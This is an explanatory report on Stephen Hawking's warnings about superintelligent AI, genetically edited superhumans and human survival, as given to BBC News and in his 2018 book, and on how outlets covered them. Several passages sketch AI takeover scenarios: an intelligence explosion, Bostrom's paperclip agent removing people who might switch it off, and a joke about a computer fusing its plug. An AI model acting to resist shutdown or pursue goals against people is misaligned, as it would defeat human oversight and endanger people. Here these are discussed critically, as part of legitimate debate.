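# BBC News and the Warnings in Stephen Hawking's Posthumous Book, October 2018

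## Hawking's warnings on the BBC before the book, 2014 to March 2018

*Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, the last book by the British physicist Stephen Hawking, came out on 16 October 2018, seven months after his death. It warned about superintelligent AI, genetically edited "superhumans" and a range of threats to human survival. Much of this was familiar to people who followed BBC News. Hawking had talked to the BBC about AI in 2014 and about human survival in 2016, and the BBC went over his predictions again when he died in March 2018. Parts of the book repeat statements he had made years earlier.

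Superintelligence means a machine intelligence that far exceeds human intelligence across most tasks, and none existed in 2014. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2014) described that year's AI as mostly specialised programs that lacked general intelligence, though some were better than any person at a narrow task such as chess. He also wrote that a superintelligence would pose existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed half the world's people but left the rest able to rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe. Gene editing means changing DNA at chosen places, most often with a tool called CRISPR-Cas9. Editing eggs, sperm or embryos is called germline editing, and the changes pass to later generations. The book discusses edited people, but the BBC reports below mention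 genetic engineering only as a possible source of viruses.

Hawking was a cosmologist, and his own research was on none of these subjects. He held Isaac Newton's old professorship at Cambridge for thirty years and was best known in physics for showing that black holes give off radiation. His illness and his writing also helped make him famous beyond physics. At 21 he learned that he had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neurone disease, and few expected him to live long, but he lived to 76. *A Brief History of Time*, his first popular book, stayed on bestseller lists for four years. The Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, had known him since they were students. Rees (2015), in *Stephen Hawking's life is a triumph of intellect over adversity*, thought that the idea of "an imprisoned mind roaming the cosmos" had gripped the public, and doubted that a geneticist with the same life story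 would have had the same appeal. Hawking also wanted to talk about more than cosmology. The BBC's Ghosh, in *The day I thought we'd unplugged Stephen Hawking*, recalled that he often brought up the social implications of research and the responsibilities of scientists.

His way of speaking probably helped too. He spoke through a computer and speech synthesiser, and by Rees's account a single sentence could take several minutes. He learned to be brief, and his "aphoristic or oracular" remarks fit easily into headlines.

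### The interview of December 2014

On 2 December 2014 Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, interviewed Hawking about a new version of his communication software. Intel had developed the system, and machine learning experts from Swiftkey, a British company, had contributed a component that learned how Hawking used language and suggested the word he might want next. Cellan-Jones explained in a BBC follow-up, *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, that he asked about AI because the software used a basic form of it. Hawking replied that the primitive forms of AI had already proved very useful. He then said, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human ..." which the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quoted near the top.

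*Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the journalist Jonathan Gornall in The National, gave a livelier account, in which a publicity interview for Intel went off course when Hawking answered a joke about his robotic voice with a prophecy. The BBC did the interview and its two accounts agree with each other, so the warning was most likely a reply to a question about AI. *Artificial intelligence*, a report by Ingham and Mollard (2014) for the news agency AFP, quoted the sentence with its first words, "But I think", which the BBC left out. Without them, Hawking's opinion reads a little more like a finding, though both versions keep "could".

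Hawking argued that once people had built an AI that could match them, it would "take off on its own", improving its own design faster and faster. Humans, who change only at the pace of biological evolution, could not compete and would be superseded. Writers on AI call this kind of self-improvement, in which each improvement speeds the next, an intelligence explosion. Much of the argument depends on that acceleration, because if every round of redesign were harder than the one before, an AI could keep improving itself and still slow down. In the remarks that the BBC printed, Hawking did not explain why he expected it to speed up.

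There is a second gap, between humans losing their place as the most capable species and humans dying out. A few weeks earlier, Bostrom had argued that most final goals an artificial agent might have would lead it to sub-goals incompatible with human survival, if it was capable enough to achieve them. His example was an agent whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Even without malice, it would have reason to eliminate people, because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. In his short answer to the BBC, Hawking gave no such argument to support his claim about "the end of the human race".

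The BBC also included a less gloomy view from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of Cleverbot, a program that learns from its past conversations and had fooled many people into thinking it was human. He believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and that it would help to solve many of the world's problems. But he also expected full AI within a few decades, and he said that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, sideline us or conceivably destroy us. He was betting on a good outcome, so he disagreed with Hawking much more about the odds than about what was possible.

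Within days, others disagreed more firmly. Ben Medlock, Swiftkey's co-founder, told the BBC that people working in AI should welcome Hawking's intervention. But he said that the field had a long history of over-optimism and that people should take claims that full AI was imminent "with a big pinch of salt". Ingham and Mollard found the experts divided. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, did not expect full AI in his lifetime. Bostrom said that the threat was not immediate, but that machines would eventually surpass biological intelligence and that the transition would carry significant existential risks. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and philosopher in Paris, gave the sharpest reply, calling the warning "over the top" and saying that Hawking had no evidence that technology would develop separately from humans.

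Ganascia was right about 2014, since no system could then redesign itself in the way Hawking described. That did not refute Hawking's claim, which was about what would follow once such a system existed. Medlock and Cohn doubted that full AI was near, but the BBC had not reported Hawking as giving any date.

The idea was not new to Hawking or to the field. In the spring of 2014 he had signed an article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, which ran in the Huffington Post and then The Independent, according to Singularity Weblog's *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion*. In the Independent version, *Stephen Hawking: Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the four wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history". In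 The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, an academic replying to the BBC interview traced the warning back to 1967, when the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff predicted that very intelligent machines would arrive suddenly, perhaps within a month or so, and leave people with no experience of handling them.

### The 2016 answer and its arithmetic

Hawking's next much-quoted warning on the BBC was about disasters in general. On 7 January 2016 he recorded that year's Reith Lectures, an annual BBC radio series, on black holes before 400 people at the Royal Institution in London. Varsity's *Hawking warns that humanity faces disaster from man-made threats* reported that someone asked him afterwards whether the world would end naturally or man would destroy it first.

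Hawking named nuclear war, catastrophic global warming and genetically engineered viruses, and expected new technologies to add to the list. He did not include AI, but David Shukman, reporting for BBC News, reminded readers that Hawking had raised it earlier (Shukman (2016) survives in a Portuguese version, and The Daily Star's *Hawking* reprints the English text). In a claim reported around the world, Hawking then said that a planetary disaster might be unlikely in any one year, but that the risk "adds up over time" and becomes a "near certainty" over the next one thousand to ten thousand years.

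He gave no figure for the yearly chance. The sum itself is easy to do, though. Call the chance of a disaster in one year p. The chance of getting through that year is 1 - p. If p stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 - p)^n, and so the chance of at least one disaster in n years is

1 - (1 - p)^n

Suppose that p is one in a thousand. This value is an illustration and not Hawking's. Over a century the formula gives 1 - 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. Over a thousand years it gives 63 per cent, and over ten thousand years 99.995 per cent. Other assumed values give very different results:

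| Assumed yearly risk p | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 300 | 28% | 96% | over 99.999% |

Hawking was right that small risks add up, but whether they add up to near certainty in the time he gave depends on the yearly risk. If that risk is one in a million, ten thousand years would probably pass without a disaster. If "near certainty" means 95 per cent, reaching it within a thousand years takes a yearly risk of about 0.3 per cent, and reaching it within ten thousand takes about 0.03 per cent. Hawking mentioned both horizons together as if the difference hardly mattered, but the first rate implies a 26 per cent chance of disaster in the next hundred years, and the second implies 3 per cent.

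The constant p is also a simplification, and Hawking's answer contains reasons to doubt it. More dangerous technologies would raise the yearly risk. But he also said that people were not going to stop making progress or reverse it, so they had to recognise the dangers and control them, and he added, "I'm an optimist, and I believe we can." If control lowered the risk fast enough, disaster would no longer be nearly certain. For example, if the yearly risk started at one in a thousand and halved every century, the total chance of disaster over all future time would level off at about 18 per cent.

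Hawking also said that a disaster on Earth would not end the human race, because by then people should have spread into space and to other stars. But he did not expect self-sustaining colonies for at least a hundred years, "so we have to be very careful in this period". The audience laughed at this remark, according to the Associated Press report in R&D World's *Hawking* (2016). In the terms set out above, colonies would turn many existential risks into merely terrible ones. They would protect humanity well against an asteroid or a nuclear war, but less obviously against the danger he had described in 2014, because a superintelligence that could outcompete people on Earth might be able to follow the colonists.

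### The BBC's retrospective of March 2018

When Hawking died, Paul Rincon of BBC News collected these predictions in an article, *Stephen Hawking's warnings*. It goes through them one at a time and is the closest the BBC came to a verdict on them before the book.

Rincon began with the idea of leaving Earth. He repeated the 2016 answer and listed AI, climate change, genetically modified viruses and nuclear war among the dangers that Hawking saw. He noted that the entrepreneur Elon Musk held similar views about settling other planets, but quoted nobody who opposed the idea.

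On AI he repeated the sentence from 2014 and reported that some academics thought it drew on outdated science fiction. He quoted one critic by name, Bradley Love, a professor at University College London. Love agreed that AI carried risks, saying that clever AI would create tremendous wealth but leave many people without jobs. Love added that anyone worried about the future of humanity should think about climate change and weapons of mass destruction "rather than fanciful killer AI robots". This is a reasonable point about priorities but a weaker answer to Hawking, who had also warned about climate change and nuclear war, and who had described to the BBC in 2014 a machine that improves itself beyond human reach, not killer robots.

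Rincon treated the climate warning more gently, although that warning contained the most extreme claim in the article. Hawking had told BBC News that the world was close to a tipping point at which warming becomes irreversible. He said President Trump's decision to leave the Paris Agreement could push the Earth past that point, until it became like Venus, with a temperature of 250 degrees and sulphuric acid rain. Rincon noted that the UN's climate panel also discusses tipping points, though it stresses the gaps in knowledge about them, and wrote that Hawking was "in plentiful company" in his concern. Many scientists did share the general worry, but Rincon cited none who supported the claim about Venus.

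In 2010 Hawking had told the Discovery Channel that aliens might raid the Earth for its resources, and that the result could resemble Columbus's arrival in America, which turned out badly for the people already there. He advised against trying to contact them. Seth Shostak of the Seti Institute, which searches for signals from other civilisations, called this "an unwarranted fear". He argued that aliens who wanted resources could find rocky planets whether or not anyone broadcast from them, and could have found ours a billion years ago. Ian Stewart, a mathematician at Warwick University, saw the logic in Hawking's comments because he did not think anyone could assume, as many people do, that wise and knowledgeable beings would be peaceful. Stewart's view that visitors might be dangerous is compatible with Shostak's argument that silence would not protect us.

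Rincon closed with a complaint about the headlines themselves. He admitted that people had asked him why the British media seemed to hang on Hawking's every word, and he quoted Rees, who said that Hawking's comments "attracted exaggerated attention even on topics where he had no special expertise", among them philosophy, aliens and intelligent machines. Rees had written nearly the same sentence in January 2015, a few weeks after the Cellan-Jones interview, in an essay that mentions the headlines about computers and the end of humanity. In his full 2018 tribute for Trinity College, Rees added that Hawking sometimes took part in media events where the promoters of a cause had written his "script". The AI warning does not look scripted in this way, because Intel was promoting a product and a warning about the end of the human race was unlikely to help sell it.

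Rees's complaint was about attention, and he did not say that the dangers were unreal. He had written about them himself. The Guardian's *Most threats to humans come from science and technology, warns Hawking* (2016) pointed out that Hawking's Reith remarks echoed Rees's 2003 book, *Our Final Century*, on the risk that humanity might destroy itself. Hawking also had some connection to the subject. CSER's *Hawking on existential risk, inequality, and humility* (2016) notes that by the end of 2016 he was an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But Rees was right on the narrower point that Hawking was not an expert on machine learning, and the advisory post did not make him one.

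Rincon replied that many people would see the "hype" as an inevitable by-product of being a household name, and would look instead to the greater good of Hawking's ability to bring science to people who might otherwise never have given it much thought. This is a fair defence of Hawking as a communicator, but it doesn't answer Rees's objection, since someone can draw millions of people to science and still get more attention on AI than his knowledge of it deserves.

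## What the book says about AI, gene editing and human survival

The book that Hawking (2018) left unfinished takes up ten questions, from "Is There a God?" to "How Do We Shape the Future?" In his introduction, Kip Thorne, a fellow physicist and a friend since 1965, wrote that six of Hawking's answers were deeply rooted in his science and that the other four could not be. Nearly all the warnings come from those four, which are about alien life, survival on Earth, settling space and AI. Thorne admired the answers anyway, but in making this distinction he conceded Rees's point about expertise.

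The book was Hawking's own idea. His daughter Lucy writes in the afterword that he wanted to collect his contemporary writings in one volume and worked on it in the last year of his life. It was still in development when he died, and his family, academic colleagues and estate completed it from a large archive of speeches, interviews and essays in which he had answered such questions. The estate thanks two dozen people for helping to compile it, including Rees and Seth Shostak, who had appeared as critics in the BBC's retrospective that March.

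In Physics World's *Stephen Hawking's final book*, the reviewer Matin Durrani called the editing seamless but complained that he kept wondering whether each sentence was old or new. Many of the earlier texts survive, so readers can check. The editing is not entirely seamless, because chapters that draw on texts from different decades sometimes contradict each other.

### The argument about AI

Hawking begins the AI chapter by claiming that machines can in principle be as intelligent as people. He sees no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes, and he thinks evolution implies that no qualitative difference separates the earthworm's brain from ours. He concludes that computers can match or exceed human intelligence. He also points out that no law of physics stops particles from computing better than they do in a human brain. The argument from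 evolution is open to the objection that gradual changes can add up to a difference in kind. In an earlier chapter, Hawking himself describes language, which earthworms lack, as a step comparable in importance with the development of DNA. The argument from physics is stronger because it doesn't depend on how brains came about.

He then gives a date, which the BBC had not reported him doing in 2014. If computers keep doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months, a trend known as Moore's Law, they are likely to overtake humans in intelligence within a hundred years. A century of such doublings would multiply both by about 10^20. But Hawking doesn't explain how much speed and memory human-level intelligence needs, or why they would be enough to produce it. Chapter 7 also gives a different timescale. He notes there that the trend has already begun to slow, and he expects little of the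 growth in electronic complexity to happen in the next hundred years.

The next stage is the intelligence explosion. Once an AI is better than people at designing AI, it can improve itself without their help, and Hawking thinks we "may" end up with machines that exceed us by more than we exceed snails. He credits the mathematician Irving Good with realising in 1965 that superhuman machines could repeatedly improve their own design. As in 2014, Hawking assumes that each improvement speeds the next, but he offers no evidence about whether redesigns would get faster or slower. For illustration, suppose the first redesign takes a year. Ten redesigns would take just under two years if each took half as long as the one before, but 1,023 years if each took twice as long.

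"The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking writes. A superintelligence produced by this process would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from their own. He compares people to ants living where a hydroelectric project will flood the land. The person in charge may have nothing against ants, but the ants will drown. So people will need to ensure goal alignment, meaning that AI systems pursue what people want.

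The anthill shows that a powerful agent can do great harm without meaning any. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals, because people will design the first AIs, whereas the ants had no part in designing the engineer. Bostrom uses his paperclip argument to try to show this, but Hawking offers no such argument. Hawking also raises a different worry, that an AI could "develop a will of its own". The remedy for a machine that faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal is to choose the goal better, but that isn't enough if its goals can change by themselves. He replies with a joke to the obvious objection that people could switch the machine off. In it, people ask a computer whether there is a God, and it answers, "There is now," and fuses the plug.

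Hawking's more immediate worry is about weapons that choose and attack their own targets. He asks whether we want cheap AI weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", on sale to criminals and terrorists. He also asks what the defence equivalent of the 2010 Flash Crash, which he blames on computerised trading, would look like. Quite simple machines, far short of superintelligence, would be dangerous even if they did exactly what their owners wanted, so Hawking wants governments to stop the arms race now.

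He is also enthusiastic about AI, which he thinks could help eradicate disease and poverty, and he describes research on implants that would let paralysed people move their bodies by thought. He mostly advises doing more research and planning ahead. People learned about fire by making mistakes and then invented the fire extinguisher, he writes, but with strong AI they may get only one chance. He praises a January 2015 open letter he had signed, which called for research on AI's effects on society, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which he had opened in Cambridge in 2016. He mentions a report to the European Parliament that wanted a kill switch in every robot, and remarks that this didn't help the crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He doesn't propose any test that a system should pass before anyone switches it on.

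### The argument about superhumans

The superhumans appear in chapter 3, which is mainly about alien life. Hawking leads up to them with a calculation about evolution. He estimates that human DNA holds about a hundred million bits of useful information, where a bit is the answer to one yes/no question, and that only a few million of these have changed in the several million years since our ape ancestors. That is about one bit a year. By contrast, some 50,000 new books are published in English every year, and at two million bits each they add a hundred billion bits. He admits that most of this is garbage, but knowledge still grows far faster than human nature changes, and the aggressive instincts that helped cavemen survive could now destroy everyone.

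Hawking says there is no time to wait for natural selection to fix this, so he expects people to redesign themselves. They will start with defects such as cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy, which are fairly easy to correct because each is controlled by a single gene. Intelligence will be much harder because it probably depends on many genes, but he is "sure" that people will learn to modify both intelligence and aggression this century. He thinks countries will probably ban the genetic engineering of humans, and that some people will be tempted to improve their memory, resistance to disease or length of life anyway. He writes that "unimproved humans" won't be able to compete with the resulting superhumans and will "presumably" "die out, or become unimportant."

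Hawking partly supports his claim that laws will fail. In chapter 7 he writes that governments will allow genetic engineering of plants and animals for economic reasons, that someone is then bound to try it on humans, and that only a totalitarian world order could prevent this. That makes an attempt likely, but it doesn't show that it will work or that many people will copy it. His last step is the weakest. People already differ a great deal in health and ability without the less gifted dying out, and he doesn't explain why edited people would have more children or why they would leave nothing for the rest to live on. He also doesn't distinguish treating one patient from germline editing, or discuss who could afford either.

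It is harder to tell whether he thought this future would be bad. In chapter 7 he writes, "I'm not advocating human genetic engineering as a good thing," and predicts only that it will probably happen in the next thousand years whether we want it or not. But in the next paragraph he writes that "in a way" the human race needs to improve its mental and physical qualities, partly to keep biological systems ahead of electronic ones. He also expresses hope in chapter 3, where he writes that people who had edited out the risk of destroying themselves would probably colonise other planets. He recommends neither a ban nor a programme of enhancement.

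Some news reports had credited Hawking with a firmer view. *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001) quoted him as telling the magazine Focus that "we should follow this road" if biological systems were to remain superior. An online post, *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, objected to such reports. It pointed out that Focus had asked him whether intelligent robots or a genetically engineered super race was the more probable successor to mankind, and it quoted him as calling urgently for direct connections between brains and computers. The book doesn't settle what he told Focus, but its disclaimer makes it poor evidence that he campaigned for genetic enhancement.

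### The argument about survival

Hawking opens chapter 7 with the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close the world is to catastrophe. In January 2018 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved it to two minutes to midnight, and he thought people should take this seriously.

Hawking argues that warming can feed itself. As polar ice melts, the Earth reflects less sunlight and warms further. Dying rainforests stop removing carbon dioxide from the air, and warmer seas may release more of it. He moves directly from these feedbacks to a Venus-like Earth, which he had also described to BBC News. The feedbacks are a good reason to cut emissions early, as he urges. But they could make warming worse without bringing the Earth anywhere near the state of Venus, and he gives no estimate of their size.

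Hawking calls nuclear war "still probably the greatest threat to humanity at the present time", and he worries about accidents and terrorists as well as governments. Yet in a question and answer at the end of the same chapter, he names an asteroid collision as the biggest threat to the planet, and he thinks we have no defence against it. In chapter 3 he guesses that such collisions happen every twenty million years on average. If so, the chance of one in the next thousand years is about 1 in 20,000, so although an asteroid might be the worst of these disasters, it adds almost nothing to the danger of the next few centuries.

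Hawking regards it as "almost inevitable" that a nuclear confrontation or an environmental catastrophe will "cripple the Earth" within a thousand years. R&D World (2016) reported that in his answer after the Reith Lecture, he called disaster a near certainty in the next 1,000 to 10,000 years. The book keeps only the shorter period, which makes the claim much stronger, because near certainty within 1,000 years requires a yearly risk about ten times as high as near certainty within 10,000. Hawking gives no figure here either.

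Hawking hopes that people will have left Earth by then, because he thinks it unwise for everyone to depend on one planet. In chapter 8 he proposes a base on the Moon by 2050 and a landing on Mars by 2070. He would spend a quarter of a per cent of world GDP on space and thinks this would still leave enough to fight climate change. A chemical rocket would need three million years to reach the nearest star system. Breakthrough Starshot, which he launched in 2016 with the entrepreneur Yuri Milner, aims to get there in just over twenty years by using lasers to push probes weighing a few grams, but the probes could not carry people or stop when they arrived.

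Hawking mixes two reasons for leaving Earth. One is insurance, and a few thousand people might be enough for that if they could live without supplies from Earth. But his dates are for reaching the Moon and Mars, and a base that still needed supplies would not survive long without Earth. His other reason is that the Earth "is becoming too small for us". Solving that would require moving billions of people, and nothing in his plans comes close to that number.

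### How old the warnings were

Much of this text had appeared before. The AI chapter even reuses parts of the BBC article of December 2014, and not only the parts that came from Hawking:

| In 2014 | Whose words they were | In the book |
|---|---|---|
| "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" | Hawking's | "redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate" |
| "he fears the consequences of creating something that can match or surpass humans" | The reporter's, paraphrasing Hawking | The same, with "I fear" |
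| "for a decently long time" | Rollo Carpenter's | The same, as the view of "others" |
| "ignored by it and sidelined, or conceivably destroyed by it" | Rollo Carpenter's | The same, in chapter 10, as Hawking's own view |

The first two rows might come from Hawking's own notes, since a reporter's paraphrase can stay very close to what the speaker said, but that wouldn't explain Carpenter's words. Most likely, Hawking or somebody preparing a text for him worked from the published article. A line from Carpenter, whom the BBC had quoted as less gloomy than Hawking, became part of Hawking's own answer. The sentence that made the headlines in 2014, about full AI spelling the end of the human race, is not in the AI chapter.

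Most of the rest of the argument dates from 2014 and 2015. The passages about the laws of physics and Irving Good come almost unchanged from The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, which Hawking signed with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek. The other three names do not appear in the chapter or the acknowledgements. The anthill comes from his answers to questions on Reddit in 2015, as Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* shows. The hundred-year forecast and the call for aligned goals match what he told a London conference that year, according to *Stephen Hawking on A.I*.

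In The Independent, the four scientists expected AI to bring "great wealth and great dislocation", but in the book Hawking says it may automate our jobs and bring "great prosperity and equality". This change is hard to explain. Hawking had sounded less optimistic in his 2015 Reddit answers, which the news site Quartz reported under the headline *Robots aren't just taking our jobs, they're making society more unequal*.

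The prediction about superhumans is much older, dating from at least twenty-two years before the book came out. In *Life in the Universe*, a lecture on his website, Hawking (1996) predicted that unimproved humans would presumably die out or become unimportant, and the passage in chapter 3 repeats the lecture almost word for word. The lecture may be older than the website's date, because in it he says that a comet has "just" hit Jupiter, which happened in 1994. He also says in the lecture that computer viruses are the only life people have created. He made the same remark in a speech at a Boston computer show, according to The Moscow Times' *Computer Virus*, and The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's birthday* dates the remark to 1994. That doesn't prove that he also mentioned superhumans in the Boston speech.

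Someone updated the lecture passage for the book. The project to map human DNA, still under way in the lecture, is complete in the book, and a human being is equivalent to fifty Harry Potter books instead of fifty Mills and Boon romances. Laws against human genetic engineering "will be passed" in the lecture and "will probably be passed" in the book. A smaller edit changes the meaning more, replacing "this race", the self-designing superhumans who might spread to the stars in the lecture, with "the human race", which makes the ending sound kinder to ordinary humans.

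The other passage on improved humans, in chapter 7, comes from *Science in the Next Millennium*, a White House lecture that Hawking gave on 6 March 1998, judging by Physics World's *Stephen Hawking goes to Washington* (1998). The lecture includes both the disclaimer about not advocating genetic engineering and the sentence that expects little change in the next hundred years. Chapter 7 forecasts much slower progress in AI than chapter 9 because its forecast was twenty years old. Some of the wording is more solemn in the book. Chapter 10 uses "a theory" for the idea that alien civilisations destroy themselves when they reach our stage, which Hawking called "a sick joke" in 1998.

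BBC News' *Hawking predicts 'GM humans'* (1999) had also reported a Cambridge lecture in which Hawking made the same forecast about improved humans, with the same disclaimer, and thought it unlikely to come true within a century.

The book's case for going into space is a decade old. SpaceRef's *NASA's 50th Anniversary Lecture By Professor Stephen Hawking* (2008) has the same comparison with Columbus and the same joke about the Big Mac. In the lecture, Hawking proposed a Moon base by 2020 and a Mars landing by 2025, and the book moves these goals to 2050 and 2070. But it repeats his estimate that people could have a base on the Moon within thirty years and reach Mars in fifty, although ten years had passed.

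## How the BBC and other outlets reported the book in October 2018

On 14 October 2018, two days before the book was published, the Sunday Times printed an extract from it alongside a news article. The newspaper introduced Hawking's prediction about superhumans as his "final prediction", although it was at least twenty-two years old. Peters (2018), in the style magazine Dazed, listed AI, superhumans, environmental catastrophe and intelligent life in the universe among the extract's topics, and asked a trend forecaster what they might mean for beauty. The news article was about superhumans, and so were many of the reports that followed.

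The article survives as a copy on a blog, Fresh Science Trends' *Stephen Hawking’s last fear was rise of the superhuman* (2018). The paper's science editor, who wrote it, made stronger claims than Hawking had. Where Hawking wrote that unimproved people would presumably die out or become unimportant, the editor wrote of a new species that "could destroy the rest of humanity". Hawking expected people to learn how to modify intelligence "during this century", but the editor wrote that wealthy people would "soon" be able to edit their own and their children's DNA.

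The reference to wealthy people was also an addition. Near the top of his Washington Post report, *Stephen Hawking feared race of ‘superhumans’ able to manipulate their own DNA*, Stanley-Becker (2018) told readers that Hawking worried about the wealthy controlling the technology. He explained only much later in the report that this idea came from the accompanying article and that Hawking had not elaborated on the gap between superhumans and everyone else. The Week's *Stephen Hawking predicted race of superhumans* did not distinguish Hawking's view from the article's, and credited him with predicting an elite class that rich parents would create. The worry is reasonable, and the US National Institutes of Health had raised it, but it does not appear in what Hawking wrote about superhumans.

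Many reporters probably had little besides the Sunday Times to work from. Durrani complained in his Physics World review that publishers normally send the magazine unsolicited books, but that it had to work to get a preview of this one. By Monday morning, outlets were already repeating the story from one another. Reisinger (2018) wrote in Fortune, in *‘Self-Designed Evolution.’ Stephen Hawking Feared the Rise of Genetically Modified Superhumans*, that some of Hawking's insights had "leaked online", although the Sunday Times had published them openly.

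Live Science's *Stephen Hawking Said 'Superhumans' Will Replace Us. Was He Right?* reversed Hawking's meaning when it reported that he had argued people would modify humans to be "more aggressive and dangerous", among other things. Hawking wrote only that people would learn to modify aggression. He thought our inherited aggression might destroy us, so he presumably meant that they would reduce it.

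### Objections to the superhumans

The Sunday Times did ask other scientists for their views. Rees pointed out that a California sperm bank offering only "elite" sperm, some of it from Nobel prize winners, had closed for lack of demand. This counts against the last step of Hawking's argument, in which edited people displace everyone else, because that would probably require a great many willing parents. It barely weakens his claim that "some people" will give in to temptation, since a handful would be enough. People who didn't want to use the sperm bank might also still want editing, because it would let both parents pass on their own genes nearly unchanged instead of replacing the father's with a stranger's.

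Rees also distinguished sharply between removing something harmful and adding an "enhancement". He called modifying the genome "a remote, risky and dubious project" because most characteristics depend on many genes. Hawking had conceded the point about genes but was still sure of success this century.

Yet Rees also wrote, in a panel of longer comments published with the article, that human mentality and physique might become malleable "within a few decades" through genetic modification and cyborg technologies. This is hard to reconcile with "remote", but he may have had different people in mind, because he went on to describe settlers on other worlds, who would have to adapt to a hostile environment and would be out of reach of regulators on Earth. He thought these settlers might lead a transition from organic to electronic intelligence. So he and Hawking disagreed much more about what parents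 on Earth would choose than about whether something could replace humans as they are now.

The article added that unnamed scientists doubted parents would risk the side effects. London's Great Ormond Street Hospital had already used gene editing to treat children with an otherwise incurable leukaemia. An uncertain treatment is easier to justify for a child who would otherwise die than for a healthy embryo with a lot to lose, which is a good reason to expect few parents to choose embryo editing while it is dangerous. But Hawking was writing about a whole century, and parents might decide differently if the technique became safer.

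Matthew Willmann, a biologist who runs Cornell University's Plant Transformation Facility, gave Live Science a reason to expect slow progress in editing human traits. Nobody can edit for a trait without knowing what the genes do. To find that out in plants, he first produces many with damaged or deadly genes, which he can do because "plants don't cry", as he put it. A similar project in humans would take far longer and be very difficult to carry out in a modern society.

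Willmann's point is the hardest of these for Hawking to answer, because it concerns the discovery that Hawking was "sure" of. It doesn't rule out that discovery, since researchers can also compare people whose genes already differ, without harming anyone. Willmann accepted that superhumans could emerge, but he thought ethical codes and laws would help prevent it, and that people could hardly break those laws without the world noticing. But Hawking had predicted laws too, and the world might notice only after a child had been born.

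Willmann was also frustrated that Hawking had made a prediction likely to scare people about a technology with great benefits. That is a fair complaint about the prediction's effect on the public, but it doesn't affect whether the prediction is true.

The Sunday Times introduced Chris Rapley, a professor of climate science at University College London, as welcoming Hawking's predictions, but quoted only his gloomy view that human brains could not cope with the damage humans were doing to the planet. The Indian newspaper Business Standard (2018), which carried an agency version the same day, ended his remarks at the same point. In the longer panel, Rapley went on to write that superhumans who could act "collectively and rationally" might save the situation, and that the demise of unaltered humans would then be both inevitable and "necessary" to prevent more damage. Hawking had predicted that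 ordinary people might die out, but he never called it necessary. Rapley's hope depends on edited people being better at cooperating, which greater intelligence would not guarantee.

### The recorded message of 15 October

The book's launch on Monday gave reporters a different story. Lucy and Tim Hawking appeared at the Science Museum in London with Fay Dowker, a former student of their father's, and Malcolm Perry and Andrew Strominger, who wrote his final research paper with him. The press conference ended with a statement Hawking had recorded using his speech synthesiser.

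In the message, given in full in the Science Museum's *Stephen Hawking on how to shape the future of humanity*, Hawking listed global warming, overpopulation, the extinction of other species, the need for renewable energy, damage to the oceans, deforestation and epidemic diseases. He did not mention AI or superhumans, or nuclear war, which in the book he considers probably the greatest threat at present. Much of the message was encouragement. He thanked Dikran Tahta, the teacher who had opened his eyes to mathematics, and hoped that science would inspire the new Einstein, "Wherever she might be."

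The Associated Press's *In posthumous message, Stephen Hawking says science under threat* (2018) described him as speaking "from beyond the grave" to warn that science and education were in danger. ITV's *Stephen Hawking delivers final message on challenges of future* used the same image, and both reports included Lucy Hawking's remark that she had turned away because she had tears in her eyes. Both also quoted his comments on Trump and Brexit, which he saw as part of a global revolt against experts. Neither mentioned that he had begun by blaming the financial crisis and austerity for cuts to science funding.

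The Independent's headline, *Stephen Hawking warns world 'in danger' from Trump and Brexit* (Dalton, 2018), was stronger still. The article reported the same message, in which Hawking said that education and science were endangered and that "we" risked cultural isolation, but he did not say that Trump and Brexit endangered the world.

Lucy Hawking's summary was gentler than the headlines. Lewin, in *Stephen Hawking's Children and Colleagues Discuss Physicist's Final Book, Legacy*, quoted her calling the book "a call to unity" and to working together on the challenges people face. She also said that it brought together the "most definitive, clearest, most authentic answers" her father had given, according to the AFP report in Dawn. Her description suggested fairly clearly that the answers were not new, but the phrase "final prediction" had already appeared in print a day earlier.

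### God, AI and the other headlines

On publication day, the Euronews article *‘There is no God and no afterlife’ Hawking concludes in final book* (Nicholls, 2018) led with Hawking's views on God, then covered aliens and time travel. The Independent quoted a more careful passage, in which Hawking wrote that everyone is free to believe what they want and that in his view "the simplest explanation is that there is no God".

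Business Insider India's *Stephen Hawking feared intelligent machines could destroy humans with weapons* (2018), published on 18 October, focused on AI and was more balanced than its headline. It included Hawking's hope that AI might eradicate disease and poverty, his condition that computers keep doubling in speed and memory, and his advice not to fear change. But the headline's "destroy" was not his word. Hawking imagined AI "potentially subduing us" with weapons beyond human understanding, in the sentence Stanley-Becker quoted.

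In Houston, the television station KHOU led with AI and superhumans together. The subjects that each report covered varied a good deal:

| Report | Opened with | Hawking on AI | Hawking on superhumans | Nuclear or environmental danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday Times article, in Fresh Science Trends | Superhumans | No | Yes | Only in Rapley's comments |
| Stanley-Becker | Superhumans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
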